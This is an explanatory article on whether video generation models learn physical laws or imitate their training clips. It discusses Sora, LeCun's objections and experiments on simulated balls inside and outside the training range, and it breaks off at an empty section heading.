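# Do video generators learn how things move, or imitate the examples they have seen?

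## How video generators work, and why it matters what they have learned

A video generator is a trained model that produces a clip from text, one or more starting frames, or both. Its clips of a ball falling off a table, or of a woman reaching for a cup, often look right. This can happen for two reasons. The model may have learned something that works like a rule, which makes the ball speed up as gravity requires from any starting height. Or the training videos may have contained so many falling balls and hands closing on cups that a near copy of one of them is enough to look right.

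A viewer cannot tell from a clip whether the generator has learned how things move or is imitating examples it has seen. The difference hardly matters in an advertisement, but several companies want to use generators as simulators in which robots and other AI agents practise. A robot will sooner or later meet a scene that nobody filmed. A generator that has learned the rules of motion can still predict correctly what will happen there, while one that relies on remembered examples will predict what happened in some other scene.

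### From noise to a clip

Ten seconds of raw high-definition video at 24 frames a second comes to about 1.5 billion numbers, most of them redundant because neighbouring pixels and neighbouring frames barely differ. Modern generators therefore work on a compressed version. OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), the technical report on its first Sora model, outlines the design. *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024) adds details for the small generators that Kang, Yue and colleagues built on the same plan.

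An autoencoder compresses the clip using an encoder, which turns it into a much smaller array of numbers. Its decoder turns such an array back into pixels. The encoder compresses over time as well as space, so one entry in the array summarises a small block of the picture across several frames. The program then cuts the array into "spacetime patches". A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, takes in these patches and relates them to one another, as a language model does with word fragments.

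The transformer removes noise, which makes the whole system a diffusion model. In training, engineers add random noise to the compressed version of a real clip and adjust the network until it predicts the clean patches from the noisy ones. To generate a new clip, the program starts from a grid of pure noise whose dimensions set the clip's length and shape. The network estimates what the clip would look like without noise, and the program moves the grid slightly toward that estimate. They repeat this over many steps until the grid holds a clean clip, which the decoder turns into pixels.

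A physics engine computes each moment from the one before, whereas a diffusion generator of this kind works on all the frames together. In the models of Kang and colleagues, every patch can use information from every other patch, earlier or later, and the attention mechanism that links them treats time and space the same way. OpenAI could also extend Sora's clips backward in time, and showed three videos that start differently but lead to the same ending. The architecture has no built-in law of motion, so if the network has one, it learned it from the data.

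Users steer the process with text, frames and a seed. OpenAI used a captioning model to write a detailed description of every training video, and a GPT language model to expand each user's short prompt. Expanding the prompt makes the output harder to judge. If the language model writes that the cup tips over and tea runs to the edge of the table, part of the physics in the video came from the prompt rather than the video generator.

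Conditioning frames are real or simulated opening frames that the model must continue. Kang and colleagues pad them with blanks to the full length of the clip, add a mask that marks which frames are given, and feed both to the network along with the noise. The seed is the number that fixes the starting noise. The same model, prompt and seed should give the same clip, and a new seed gives a different one. When the opening frames determine the motion that follows, as with a ball rolling freely, clips from different seeds should show the same motion, even if they differ in other ways.

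It helps to write down what the training rewards. Kang and colleagues describe a physical scene by a list of hidden quantities $z$, such as position and velocity, which change by a law $F$, and by a rendering function $R$ that turns them into an image $I$. With a time $\delta$ between frames,

$$z_{t+1} = z_t + \delta F(z_t), \qquad I_t = R(z_t).$$

The generator receives only the images. Given the first $c$ frames of a clip of $L$ frames, training pushes down

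$$-\log p_\theta(I_{c+1},\dots,I_L \mid I_1,\dots,I_c),$$

which is small when the model, with parameters $\theta$, assigns high probability to the frames that really came next. Neither $z$ nor $F$ appears in it. A network that worked out the velocity and applied the law would score well, and so would a network that matched the frames by any other means.

### The world-simulator claim and LeCun's objection

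In its report of February 15, 2024, OpenAI claimed that scaling up video generation is "a promising path towards building general purpose simulators of the physical world". As evidence, it cited clips from its Sora model in which people and objects kept their places in three dimensions as the camera moved around them, and often persisted when they were hidden or out of the frame. A painter's strokes stayed on the canvas, and a man left bite marks in a burger. When prompted with the word "Minecraft", Sora rendered the game world and also controlled the player. The model had no built-in assumptions about objects or depth, and OpenAI called these abilities "purely phenomena of scale". It also reported that glass did not shatter properly, eating did not always change the food, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere.

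All of this evidence consisted of sample clips. OpenAI described its evaluation as qualitative and left out the details of the model, so readers cannot check whether the painter at the canvas closely resembles one in the training set.

Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, objected within days. He wrote that generating pixels in order to model the world for action is "as wasteful and doomed to failure" as an older approach to classification that the field had largely given up (The Decoder, *Meta's chief AI researcher says OpenAI's "world simulator" Sora is a dead end*). He argued that because text consists of a finite set of symbols, a model can give each possible next symbol a probability. A camera image, however, is continuous and has a vast number of dimensions, and much of what it will show next, such as the exact flutter of each leaf, is unpredictable and irrelevant. A model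 that must produce every pixel spends its effort on these details. LeCun's alternative, V-JEPA, hides parts of a video and predicts an abstract description of the missing parts instead of their pixels.

LeCun also argued that producing mostly realistic videos from prompts "does not indicate that a system understands the physical world", a remark that VIVE, the headset maker, reproduces on its blog. This argument has held up better than his forecast of failure. Generators have improved a great deal since 2024, but that is consistent with his position, because Landymore, in *OpenAI's Video-Generating AI Is "Doomed to Failure," Says Meta's Top AI Scientist*, reports that he is content with the method for making videos and dismisses it only as a way to learn how the world works. LeCun is plainly right that a good-looking clip is not evidence that a generator has learned a rule. Whether pixel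 prediction wastes effort is a separate engineering question, and a wasteful method might still arrive at a rule.

He still holds this view. AMI Labs (2026), the company he now chairs, states that much real-world sensor data is unpredictable and that generative approaches do not work well on it. In October 2026 the company released H-JEPA, a layered version of his design. H-JEPA raised the success rate of planning in a simulated maze from 18% to 73%, according to *世界模型* (2026), a survey of the field in the Chinese science daily 科技日报, republished by the news agency Xinhua. This is a good result for planning with abstract predictions, but it is not evidence about what a pixel generator has or has not learned.

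In *对话智源王仲远*, by the journalist 董 (2026), Wang Zhongyuan, who heads the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, argues that video generators are not world models, because a world model must predict the next physical state, while a video generator will readily produce a herd of flying pigs. The pigs are a weak example, since a conventional physics engine will also show them if someone switches gravity off. Wang's other example is stronger. If the camera turns away from a clock and returns ten seconds later, the clock should have moved on by ten seconds. Wang says mainstream generators still get such things wrong over long clips. *From language models to world models*, from the French data-protection authority CNIL, raises a different difficulty, that a finished clip doesn't let anyone try another action and see what would have happened.

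Vincent Sitzmann of MIT sees in video generators "a glimpse of a universal simulator". In MIT CSAIL's *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models*, he argues that physics simulators are too complicated to write by hand in practice, whereas generators learn physics from data. He acknowledges that the models forget. For example, a player in a generated Minecraft world can look at a mountain, turn away, and find it gone when they turn back.

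Part of this disagreement is over what "world model" means. If the term covers any model that predicts how an environment will change, however it does so internally, then a generator that continues a video from its opening frames is a world model. The open questions are how well it predicts and by what means.

### The models of late 2026

Sora, the product that started the argument, has closed. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* says the app and website shut on April 26, 2026, and gives September 24 as the closing date for the interface that let other companies' software use the model. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) explained that Sora was using a lot of computing power when every leading lab was short of it. The model had also fallen behind: DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* put Sora 2 Pro 19th on one text-to-video leaderboard. OpenAI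 kept the idea behind Sora, however. Its *Sora 2 is here* (2025) had called the first Sora "the GPT‑1 moment for video", and when the company announced the closure, it told Axios that the team would continue research on world simulation, now for robotics. In October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reported that the company meant to bring the model back.

Its rivals' clips now commonly run for 15 to 30 seconds and include sound, and a model with openly available weights ranks among the top three, according to gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026). In October, the Chinese benchmark SuperCLUE scored models on turning a still image into video. MiniMax H3 led with 71.46, ahead of Google's Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash (67.38), Alibaba's Wan 3.0 (66.63), xAI's Grok Imagine Video 1.5 (65.79), ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 (64.63) and Kuaishou's Kling V3 Pro (64.06).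 快科技's *中国AI视频模型比拼* (2026), which published the scores, notes that some models, including Seedance and Gemini Omni, received zeros on tasks that their content rules or length limits blocked.

In mid-November, Seedance 2.0 and 2.5 ranked sixth and seventh and Wan 3.0 eighth on Arena, a site where people vote between clips without knowing which model made them. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) cautions that such votes record what users like and do not measure absolute ability. The problem is worse for physics, since 科技日报 notes that world models have no accepted standard test like those for language models, and that some of the people who build the benchmarks also compete on them.

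Some video generators respond to a user as they run, instead of producing a fixed clip. Google DeepMind announced its newest interactive model, Genie 4, on October 27, 2026 (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026). A user can move through a generated world and change it with typed instructions while it runs. Google DeepMind says that objects collide, water flows and characters behave naturally in these worlds. It also says that continuous interaction lasts about a minute, that objects can drift or change over time, and that the model has trouble with several independent agents in one scene. Genie 4 relies on Gemini, Google's family of language models, to interpret prompts and make plans. In a robotics demonstration, a Gemini model wrote out the steps of a task and passed them to Genie 4 as captions, so the sensible order of the robot's movements is not evidence that the video model planned them.

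### Telling a rule from a stock of cases

Suppose a generator has trained on clips of a ball rolling at constant speed, with speeds from 1 to 4 units in steps of 0.01. An in-distribution test uses a speed from the same range, such as 2.503, which isn't in the training clips but lies between two speeds that are. An out-of-distribution test uses a speed outside the range, such as 6. A combinatorial test combines elements that each appeared in training but never in the same scene. For example, the training clips might show a ball striking a jar and a ball striking a bar, while the test clip has the jar and the bar together. These definitions come from Kang and colleagues, who place combinatorial tests between the other two and consider them the most useful in practice.

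Now compare two imaginary models. One applies a rule: take the distance the ball covered between the last two frames and add it again,

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + (x_t - x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the ball's position in frame $t$. The other merely replays the stored clip whose speed is nearest. At 2.503 the rule gives 2.503 and the replay gives 2.50, a gap that vanishes in the error of reading positions off pixels. At 6 the rule gives 6 and the replay gives 4.

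More training data within the range does not help distinguish a model that has learned the rule from one that replays examples. If the engineers include ten times as many speeds between 1 and 4, the replaying model becomes ten times more accurate there, but it still gives 4 when the ball moves at 6. Small errors on familiar scenes and steady improvement with scale are therefore not evidence that a model has learned a rule. Combinatorial tests don't settle the question either, because a model might pass by combining pieces of stored clips, as long as each individual collision resembles one it was trained on.

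Testing a model outside its training range requires knowing what that range was. Outsiders do not know what videos went into Seedance or Gemini Omni, and with training sets of that size it is hard to name an everyday scene that is certainly absent. Kang and colleagues therefore trained small models from scratch on simulated clips, and found almost perfect predictions inside the training range and large errors outside it. They also assumed that a model's internal knowledge could not be examined, which left its predictions as the only evidence. Researchers have since begun to read physical quantities from inside such networks. A failure outside the range still shows that the clip does not follow the physical rule, but it is no longer enough by itself to show that the network has no variable for speed.

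The example of the woman reaching for the cup raises a second question, which measurements on rolling balls don't answer. Does the generator have an internal variable that represents her goal, so that her hand takes a correct new path when the cup moves or a vase blocks the way, or does it reproduce only how reaching usually looks?

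## Simulated balls: what the models predict inside and outside their training range

Kang and colleagues trained their models from scratch on simulated clips so they would know the training range exactly. The simulator also gave them the correct position of every ball in every frame. Real footage has no such record, and its textures and bending objects may make the physics harder for a model to learn and the predicted clips harder to measure.

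One part of each model, the autoencoder, was already trained, and the researchers left its weights unchanged. Because it was built to compress ordinary video, it might have blurred the balls and added errors of its own, so the researchers ran simulated clips through it and measured the ball speeds again. For a ball rolling at constant speed, the measurement error rose only from 0.0099 to 0.0105.

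### The clips, the models and the measurement

The physics engine Box2D simulated three kinds of motion in a two-dimensional world 10 units wide. In the uniform-motion clips, one ball rolls horizontally at constant speed. In the collision clips, two balls of different sizes roll toward each other and bounce apart without losing energy. In the parabola clips, a ball sets off horizontally and falls under gravity. All balls have the same density, so a ball's size reveals its mass, which matters for predicting a collision. Each clip has 32 frames and lasts 3.2 seconds.

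In the training clips, the balls had speeds of 1 to 4 and radii of 0.7 to 1.5, in the simulator's units. The out-of-distribution tests used speeds of 0 to 0.8 or 4.5 to 6, and radii of 0.3 to 0.6 or 1.5 to 2. Some tests put only the speed out of range, some only the radius, and some both. Each kind of motion had training sets of 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million clips, and three sizes of diffusion transformer (DiT): DiT-S with 22.5 million parameters, DiT-B with 89.5 million and DiT-L with 310 million. Some experiments also used a larger model, DiT-XL, with 456 million.

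Every model received the first three frames. Two frames are enough to show a ball's speed, and a third shows whether that speed is changing, so the opening frames determine the rest of the motion. In the collision clips, the balls don't touch during the first four frames, so their initial speeds are visible.

To score a clip, a program located each ball by averaging the positions of the pixels in its colour, then took the speed from the ball's movement between frames. The error is the average gap between this speed and the true one,

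$$e=\frac{1}{N|T|}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t\in T}\left|v^i_t-\hat v^i_t\right|,$$

where $N$ is the number of balls, $T$ the set of frames in which the balls are fully in view, $v^i_t$ the speed of ball $i$ in the generated clip and $\hat v^i_t$ its speed in the simulator. In collision clips only the frames after the impact count. Reading speeds off pixels is slightly inexact, and the same program gives an error of 0.010 on the true uniform-motion clips. No model could be expected to do better than that.

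### Errors inside and outside the range

Inside the training range, the models came close to this floor. On uniform motion, DiT-S had an error of 0.022 after training on 30,000 clips, and DiT-L had an error of 0.012 after training on 3 million. Outside the range, that DiT-L model had an error of 0.427, about 35 times as large.

A model that replaced every unfamiliar speed with the nearest trained one would miss by 0.2 to 1 on the slow balls and by 0.5 to 2 on the fast ones. The 0.427 average also includes balls with a familiar speed and an unfamiliar size. It is consistent with this kind of replacement but cannot establish it. Kang and colleagues ran separate experiments, with gaps in the training speeds and with balls that reversed direction, to find out what the models did instead of applying the rule.

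Neither more data nor a larger model reliably reduced out-of-range error. As the number of training clips increased, DiT-B's error on uniform motion fell from 0.433 to 0.328, then rose to 0.358. The larger DiT-XL did no better on uniform motion, so Kang and colleagues did not train it on the other two kinds. *Programmatic Video Prediction Using Large Language Models* (Tang, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) lists the out-of-range errors that the table gives for two of the three kinds of motion. The 0.328 comes from Kang and colleagues because the later paper repeats 0.433 in its place.

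| Motion and model | 30,000 clips | 300,000 clips | 3 million clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, DiT-S | 0.435 | 0.293 | 0.288 |
| Uniform, DiT-B | 0.433 | 0.328 | 0.358 |
| Uniform, DiT-L | 0.378 | 0.385 | 0.427 |
| Collision, DiT-S | 0.187 | 0.200 | 0.153 |
| Collision, DiT-B | 0.241 | 0.166 | 0.211 |
| Collision, DiT-L | 0.270 | 0.173 | 0.161 |

Kang and colleagues conclude that scaling has little effect on these errors or makes them worse. This fits DiT-L on uniform motion, where the error grew with more data. It is too strong for DiT-S on uniform motion, where the error fell by a third, and for DiT-L on collisions, where it fell by 40%. The table gives only one figure per cell, so it is hard to say which of these changes would recur if the models were retrained. Still, the lowest error in the table, 0.153, is almost seven times the same model's error on collisions inside the training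 range.

The in-range collision results are also evidence against the simplest form of copying, in which a model replays the nearest training clip. Two speeds and two radii determine a collision, so 30,000 clips spread evenly over these four quantities would cover only about 13 values of each, with neighbouring speeds nearly a quarter of a unit apart. Replaying the nearest clip would usually produce a larger error than the 0.024 to 0.030 that the three models had in range after training on 30,000 clips. The models must have been interpolating between training clips, which is more capable than replay but doesn't work for speeds beyond the training range.

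### New combinations of familiar objects

It took scientists centuries to formulate Newton's laws, as Kang and colleagues remark on their project page, whereas a child can guess what will happen when familiar things meet in a new arrangement. Their second test asks for the easier ability. They used PHYRE, a two-dimensional simulator in which objects fall and knock into one another. Every scene held a red ball and four objects chosen from eight types, which included moving grey balls, a fixed black bar, a jar and a standing stick. The number of ways to choose is

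$$\binom{8}{4}=70,$$

and each choice is called a template. They generated 100,000 clips for each training template, with random sizes and positions, and kept ten templates out of training altogether. Since all objects start at rest, one conditioning frame was enough. DiT-S could not cope with scenes this busy, so most of the work fell to DiT-XL.

Because the objects were irregular and similar in colour, their speed could not be measured automatically, so ten people judged the clips instead. Each watched 100 generated clips from the unseen templates and decided, on first impression, whether the events obeyed physical laws. They rejected 67% of the clips as violating those laws when DiT-XL had trained on 6 templates, 18% when it had trained on 30, and 10% when it had trained on 60. For the smaller DiT-B, trained on all 60, they rejected 24%. On new clips from templates in the training set,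 they rejected only 2% or 3% for every model.

This is real generalization, because no training clip showed those four objects together and the best model still produced a believable outcome nine times in ten. But the test scenes were not very far from the training scenes. Even the set of six templates included every pair of object types, so the model had seen any two of them interact. With 60 templates, the test scenes were closer still. Swapping one object in a test template for one of the four absent types gives 16 other templates. At most nine of those were held out, so at least seven were in training. A model could pass by combining familiar collisions between pairs, without learning a law that holds for new speeds or masses.

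Two smaller experiments show this kind of assembly. In one training set, each clip showed either a blue square sliding while a red ball stood still, or the ball bouncing off a wall while the square stood still. The trained model correctly showed both moving at once. In the other set, half the clips showed two balls colliding and half showed a red ball bouncing off a wall, and the model produced a collision followed by a bounce. But when the bouncing clips contained no red ball, the red ball sometimes vanished after the collision, which we wouldn't expect if the model were applying a rule about balls and walls.

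Kang and colleagues advise developers to add variety to their training data, not just volume. Their experiment increased variety and volume together, going from 600,000 clips to 3 million to 6 million. The low rejection rate on familiar templates suggests that 100,000 clips per template were already plenty, which supports their interpretation. But they did not test a model trained on 6 million clips from only six templates, which would have separated the effect of volume from that of variety.

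The 10% also counts only the clips that looked absurd, not all the clips that were wrong. The rejected clips mostly showed objects disappearing or losing their shape, such as a rigid bar that broke on contact and then mended itself. Other clips looked fine but differed from the simulator's result. For example, when a ball and a gap differ in width by about a pixel, the picture does not show whether the ball fits through, so the model may generate the wrong outcome without anyone noticing.

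### Model size and earlier training

All these models are small, and an ability that is missing at 310 million parameters might appear at many billions. The flat trend from DiT-S to DiT-L covers only a 14-fold increase in size, which is too little to rule that out. *Learning How the World Evolves* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a better reason to doubt that size was the obstacle. The study used the same simulator with five kinds of motion, trained its own 106-million-parameter DiT-S, and measured errors in position. The DiT-S's error rose from 0.081 inside the training range to 0.705 outside it on uniform motion, and from 0.069 to 0.369 on average across the five kinds. A second model, with a different design and only 4.1 million parameters, had errors of 0.044 inside the range and 0.046 outside it on uniform motion. The task therefore does not need a large network, although a much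 larger one of the usual design might also solve it.

This replication is a little rough, because Li and colleagues report a single run of each model and trained for 10,000 or 20,000 steps, compared with 100,000 in the original. Their results also differ from the original on the effect of doubling the resolution to 256 by 256 pixels. Kang and colleagues saw a similar generalization error, while Li and colleagues found that the DiT-S became worse outside the training range. When one model had to learn all five kinds of motion, its average out-of-range error rose from 0.222 to 0.592.

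A model pretrained on millions of ordinary videos might have some knowledge of motion that a model trained from scratch on simulated clips lacks. Kang and colleagues tested this by training Stable Video Diffusion, an openly available pretrained generator, on uniform motion for another 300,000 steps. Its error outside the training range was 0.908, compared with 0.358 for their own DiT-B, which was trained from scratch. They attribute this to internet video being too different from the simulated scenes. But the pretrained model's error was also nearly four times higher inside the range, at 0.051 against 0.014, so it had adapted poorly to the clips in general. One badly adapted model is weak evidence about what pretraining can do, though it does show that pretraining doesn't automatically improve predictions outside the range.

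Describing the initial state explicitly did not help either. In another collision experiment, Kang and colleagues gave DiT-B this information as numbers or as text, in addition to the frames. Errors stayed about the same inside the training range. Outside it, they were slightly higher with the numbers and much higher with the text. The frames evidently already contained the necessary information, and the team suspects that the extra inputs gave the model more patterns to overfit.

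### Systems that do extrapolate

The result looks unsurprising, because many kinds of neural networks predict badly beyond their training data. Kang and colleagues reasonably reply that it was worth testing because OpenAI had suggested in its Sora report that video generators might become an exception. On their project page, however, they make the broader claim that video generation "fails to learn physical laws from video data, even with scaling". Later work on the same simulator shows that the failure is specific to a particular way of building and training a generator.

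The small model of Li and colleagues rests on a 2021 result by Xu and colleagues, that outside its training data a network follows the tendencies of its architecture. They therefore put motion into the architecture. An encoder reduces each opening frame to a set of coordinates $s$ that describe where things are and how far they extend. Subtracting the coordinates of successive frames gives a velocity $v$, and subtracting the velocities gives an acceleration $a$. With one frame as the unit of time, the model then steps forward by

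$$a_{t-2}=a_{t-3}+f_\theta,\qquad v_{t-1}=v_{t-2}+a_{t-2},\qquad s_t=s_{t-1}+v_{t-1}.$$

Only $f_\theta$, the change in acceleration, comes from a trained network. Finally, a decoder shifts the pixels of the last of the opening frames to match the new coordinates.

This design extrapolates well. After training on red balls that moved from left to right, the model correctly predicted the motion of a blue square moving from right to left. It succeeds because its equations keep acceleration constant when $f_\theta$ is zero, which is already the right law for a rolling or falling ball at any speed. On those clips the network only had to locate the ball. In a collision, however, the velocity changes abruptly, and the trained part has to supply the change. The model's error after impact rose from 0.063 inside the training range to 0.104 outside it, a much wider gap than on uniform motion, though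 the DiT-S did far worse, going from 0.070 to 0.333. When Li and colleagues removed the stepping equations and let the network predict the next coordinates directly, the average gap between in-range and out-of-range error grew from 0.013 to 0.168.

Tang and colleagues put a rule into their system in another way, by having a language model that can also read images write three programs. One program finds the objects, another moves them and a third draws the result. An optimizer then sets the remaining constants from ten example clips. On uniform motion, the velocity error was 0.0147 inside the training range and 0.0150 outside it. (An appendix gives 0.0187 and 0.0176 for the same setting.) Galileo, an older system that fits the settings of a physics engine to a video, was almost as steady, at 0.0163 and 0.0173. However, the programs of Tang and colleagues also run on a ready-made physics engine,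 for which the paper cites a guide to Box2D, the engine used to make the clips. Their system had to identify the objects and set the constants, but it did not have to learn from pixels that a ball keeps its speed.

A third system has no equations of motion built in. Lin, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Physical Video Generation with Diffusion Timestep Tokens via Reinforcement Learning*, turned each frame into 16 symbols and trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to continue the sequence. After this training, its out-of-range error on uniform motion was 0.763, higher than that of any model in the table. They then rewarded it for clips in which the balls had the right speed and size, and the error dropped to 0.057. The reward used true speeds from the simulator, which a generator doesn't get from watching video, and the rewarded clips also widened the range of training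 speeds from 1.5–3.5 to 1–4. The test speeds, below 0.8 or above 4.5, were still outside that range. This result is the most direct evidence on this testbed that training can produce good extrapolation in a model without built-in equations of motion.

### What simple scenes can and cannot settle

In *The Seriality Gap in Video Diffusion Models*, Diaz Chao, Preechakul and colleagues (2026) defend testing models on plain discs against a plain background. They argue that natural video is harder because it adds clutter and uncertainty, but that it still requires a model to work out what each event causes. A model that fails with discs, they argue, has a weakness that may well persist in richer scenes.

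The simple scenes may also be unfair to the models, because training on a narrow range of speeds rewards a model no more for learning the law of inertia than for interpolating between examples. Training on varied real footage might penalise interpolation more often, and experiments with discs cannot rule that out.

Simple scenes can also make a model look better than it is. The clips of Kang and colleagues contain at most one collision between balls, and their models predicted it almost perfectly inside the training range. Diaz Chao and colleagues put five balls in a box and let them keep colliding. They compared each generated frame with what a simulator would produce from the generated frame five steps earlier, so that small mistakes could not pile up in the score. An ordinary diffusion model's error still grew as the clips got longer and the collisions followed one another in longer chains.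 Balls passed through each other, merged or swapped colours. With a single ball in the box, the growth in error largely disappeared, which rules out clip length as the cause.

Adding denoising steps beyond about 50 did not help. Diaz Chao and colleagues prove that when the opening frames determine the rest of the clip, a network that removes noise perfectly could recover the whole clip in one step, so further steps add no sequential computation that the network lacked. Adding layers to the network did help, as did generating the clip a few frames at a time, in order. This weakness is separate from the failure to extrapolate, because a model could have the right rule for one collision and still lose track of the tenth.

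Researchers have begun to compare familiar and unfamiliar conditions in richer scenes. *What about gravity in video generation?* (2025) does this with objects that fall, fly or slide down ramps, to test training with a physics-based reward. *ACWM-Phys* (2026) does it with video models that predict the results of a robot's actions. Errors rose under unfamiliar conditions, most of all for cloth, sand and other material that deforms or scatters on contact. The paper attributes this to the models, which "still rely heavily on appearance statistics". That may be right, but cloth and sand are also harder to predict for a model that has the right physics, so the rise in error alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

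## Which training examples the models copy

Kang and colleagues deliberately left gaps or coincidences in the training data and looked at how the generated motion went wrong, to find out what their models did instead of applying a rule. They concluded that the models generalize in a "case-based" way, by mimicking the closest training example. Some of their results support this description better than others, and the collision result is evidence against it.

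### A gap in the middle speeds

The simplest experiment used one ball rolling at constant speed. The training clips had speeds from 1.0 to 1.25 and from 3.75 to 4.0, and the test clips opened with balls at speeds between those two ranges. Each ball should keep its starting speed, but a model that copies the nearest training example would slow a ball from 2 to 1.25 and speed one up from 3 to 3.75.

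Kang and colleagues saw this kind of pull toward the two ends when the training clips left out a middle range of speeds. The three opening frames showed the ball's true speed, but the ball tended to speed up or slow down in the frames the model generated. When they narrowed the gap in training speeds, the model got most of the missing speeds right. Putting back some speeds from inside the gap also helped. Every training set held 200,000 clips, so the improvement came from the wider spread of speeds, not from extra data.

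The gap covered five-sixths of the speed range from 1 to 4, leaving two bands that were each only 0.25 wide. A model could assign every training clip one of two speeds, "slow" or "fast", and be off by at most 0.125. Fitting the clips therefore hardly required learning that speed varies continuously.

The model could also produce this pull toward the ends without copying training examples. It could have learned a smooth S-shaped curve that relates the speed in the opening frames to the speed in the rest of the clip, flat near the two bands and steep in the middle. Around an opening speed of 2.5, the generated speed should jump suddenly from 1.25 to 3.75 if the model copies, but take some values in between if it learned the curve. Kang and colleagues plot the generated speeds but do not discuss this difference.

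### Collisions with missing pairs of speeds

When two balls collide head-on without losing energy, their masses and velocities before the impact determine their velocities afterwards:

$$v_1'=\frac{(m_1-m_2)v_1+2m_2v_2}{m_1+m_2},\qquad v_2'=\frac{(m_2-m_1)v_2+2m_1v_1}{m_1+m_2}.$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses, and velocities to the right are positive. Suppose a ball of radius 0.7 rolls right at speed 3 and meets a ball of radius 1.4 rolling left at speed 2. A disc's mass grows with the square of its radius, so the larger ball has four times the mass. By the formula, the small ball bounces back at speed 5 and the large one stops.

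Each pair of initial speeds is a point on a plane. Kang and colleagues removed one or more squares from this plane, trained on the rest, and measured the error after the impact for pairs of speeds inside and outside the training region. They averaged the error at each point over many combinations of ball sizes.

They describe the results in terms of the convex hull of the training data, the smallest convex region that contains every training point. On a plane, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points. A hole in the middle of the training region lies inside the hull even though it contains no training clips, while a square beyond the outer edge lies outside.

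Errors inside the hull of the trained speeds stayed about as small as on the trained speeds themselves, even when the hole in the training data was very large, but errors outside the hull were large. This is the pattern expected from interpolation. A model that had learned the collision rule would also have small errors outside the hull, and a model that copied the nearest clip would get worse toward the middle of a hole, where the nearest clip is farther away.

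Interpolation is enough because, if the sizes of the balls are fixed, the fractions multiplying $v_1$ and $v_2$ in the formula are constants, so the final velocities depend linearly on the initial ones. A network that fits a flat surface to the training points will predict the correct velocities inside the hole without representing momentum or energy. The same surface would also be correct beyond the edge of the training data, but the models did not extend it there.

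The models cope with a large hole in the collision data but not with the gap in the rolling-ball data. One likely reason is that a hole surrounded by training data removes only certain combinations of speeds. A ball moving at 2.5 still appears in training with a partner at some other speed, whereas the rolling-ball experiment removed the speeds in the gap altogether.

Being inside the convex hull of the training data therefore does not reliably predict where a model will succeed, because a rolling ball at 2.5 is also inside it. *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) found that closeness to the training data predicts accuracy better than being inside the hull does.

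The answer also depends on which quantities define the hull. Kang and colleagues defined it by two speeds, but the network receives images, and one frame of 128 by 128 pixels with three colour values per pixel contains 49,152 numbers. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that in data with more than about 100 dimensions, a new example almost never falls inside the hull of the old ones. If pixel values defined the hull, nearly every test would therefore count as extrapolation, including those that the models passed almost perfectly.

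### The ball that turns around

Kang and colleagues next trained two models on clips of balls rolling at speeds from 2.5 to 4.0. One model trained only on balls moving from left to right, while the other also trained on mirrored clips, in which the balls moved from right to left. The test balls were slower, with speeds from 1.0 to 2.5. A model that had learned that balls roll at constant velocity would keep them moving slowly in the same direction, whether or not it had trained on mirrored clips.

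The model trained without mirrored clips kept every ball moving in the right direction, but too fast. The model trained with them occasionally reversed a slow ball just after the opening frames. Kang and colleagues suggest that this happened because the closest training example was a mirrored clip.

A strict nearest match, however, would never reverse the ball. For a ball moving right at 1.0, the nearest trained velocity is 2.5 to the right, which differs by 1.5, while 2.5 to the left differs by 3.5. But a ball at that speed moves only about 1.3 pixels per frame, so its direction is faint in the opening frames. A model that picks with some randomness among roughly similar clips might sometimes pick a mirrored one. This would be consistent with occasional reversals, though the paper does not report how often they happened.

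Smooth interpolation explains the reversals even less well. With mirrored clips, the training velocities run from −4 to −2.5 and from 2.5 to 4, so a velocity of 1 lies between the two groups. A smooth curve rising from one group to the other might give the ball the wrong speed, but it would not normally reverse its direction. Of all the experiments, this one is the hardest to explain without something like retrieval.

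An appendix to the paper lists mirroring as the standard setting for all the models, not just those in this test. Some of the error on slow balls in the main tests may therefore come from balls that reversed direction, which would raise the average error more than a change of speed alone would.

### Colour against shape

If a model matches new scenes to old ones, some features must count for more than others in the match. Kang and colleagues tested colour, size, speed and shape against one another in pairs. To compare colour with shape, they used training clips that each showed either a red ball or a blue square, and test clips that opened with a red square or a blue ball. Under the laws of motion, neither object should change colour or shape. A model that copies must match the red square either to the training balls by colour or to the training squares by shape.

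Immediately after the opening frames, red squares turned into balls and blue balls turned into squares in all 1,400 test cases. After training on small red balls and large blue balls, with radii of 0.7 and 1.4, the model also kept the colour and changed the size in all 202 test cases. The six pairwise comparisons ranked colour first, followed by size, speed and shape. Kang and colleagues suggest that shape's low rank may explain why video generators often have trouble keeping an object's shape.

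The middle of this ranking is less firm than it appears. When further tests varied size and speed over continuous ranges instead of using two extreme values, the model usually got both right in new combinations, with a slight preference for size at the extremes. It also usually combined colour and size correctly, with small shifts in size. But it still strongly favoured colour over speed. After training on slow red balls and fast blue ones, it made slow blue balls much faster and never changed a ball's colour.

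Kang and colleagues ran control tests for size and speed in which all the balls were red. Predictions stayed accurate even for extreme values, so the errors in the contests came from the conflict between attributes, not from a general difficulty with extreme sizes or speeds.

These contests do not establish copying, because a model could get the same results by following a false rule. In every training clip of the colour–shape contest, objects keep their shape and red objects are round. These two regularities first conflict in the test. A model that turns a red square into a ball has followed the second, which it may have learned as a general association without reproducing any particular clip.

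Image classifiers have a similar preference, even though they output only a label and have no picture to copy. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), Scimeca, Oh and colleagues trained classifiers on pictures in which colour, size, shape and orientation all predicted the correct label equally well. They then separated these cues to see which ones each network used. All three types of network relied mainly on colour, and the one that also used other cues favoured size, then shape, then orientation. Kang and colleagues found the same order for colour, size and shape, the three attributes that both teams tested. Scimeca and colleagues argue that networks prefer colour to shape because it takes less information to describe, and because far more settings of a network's parameters give a solution based on the simpler cue.

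### Pixels, encoders and the order of attributes

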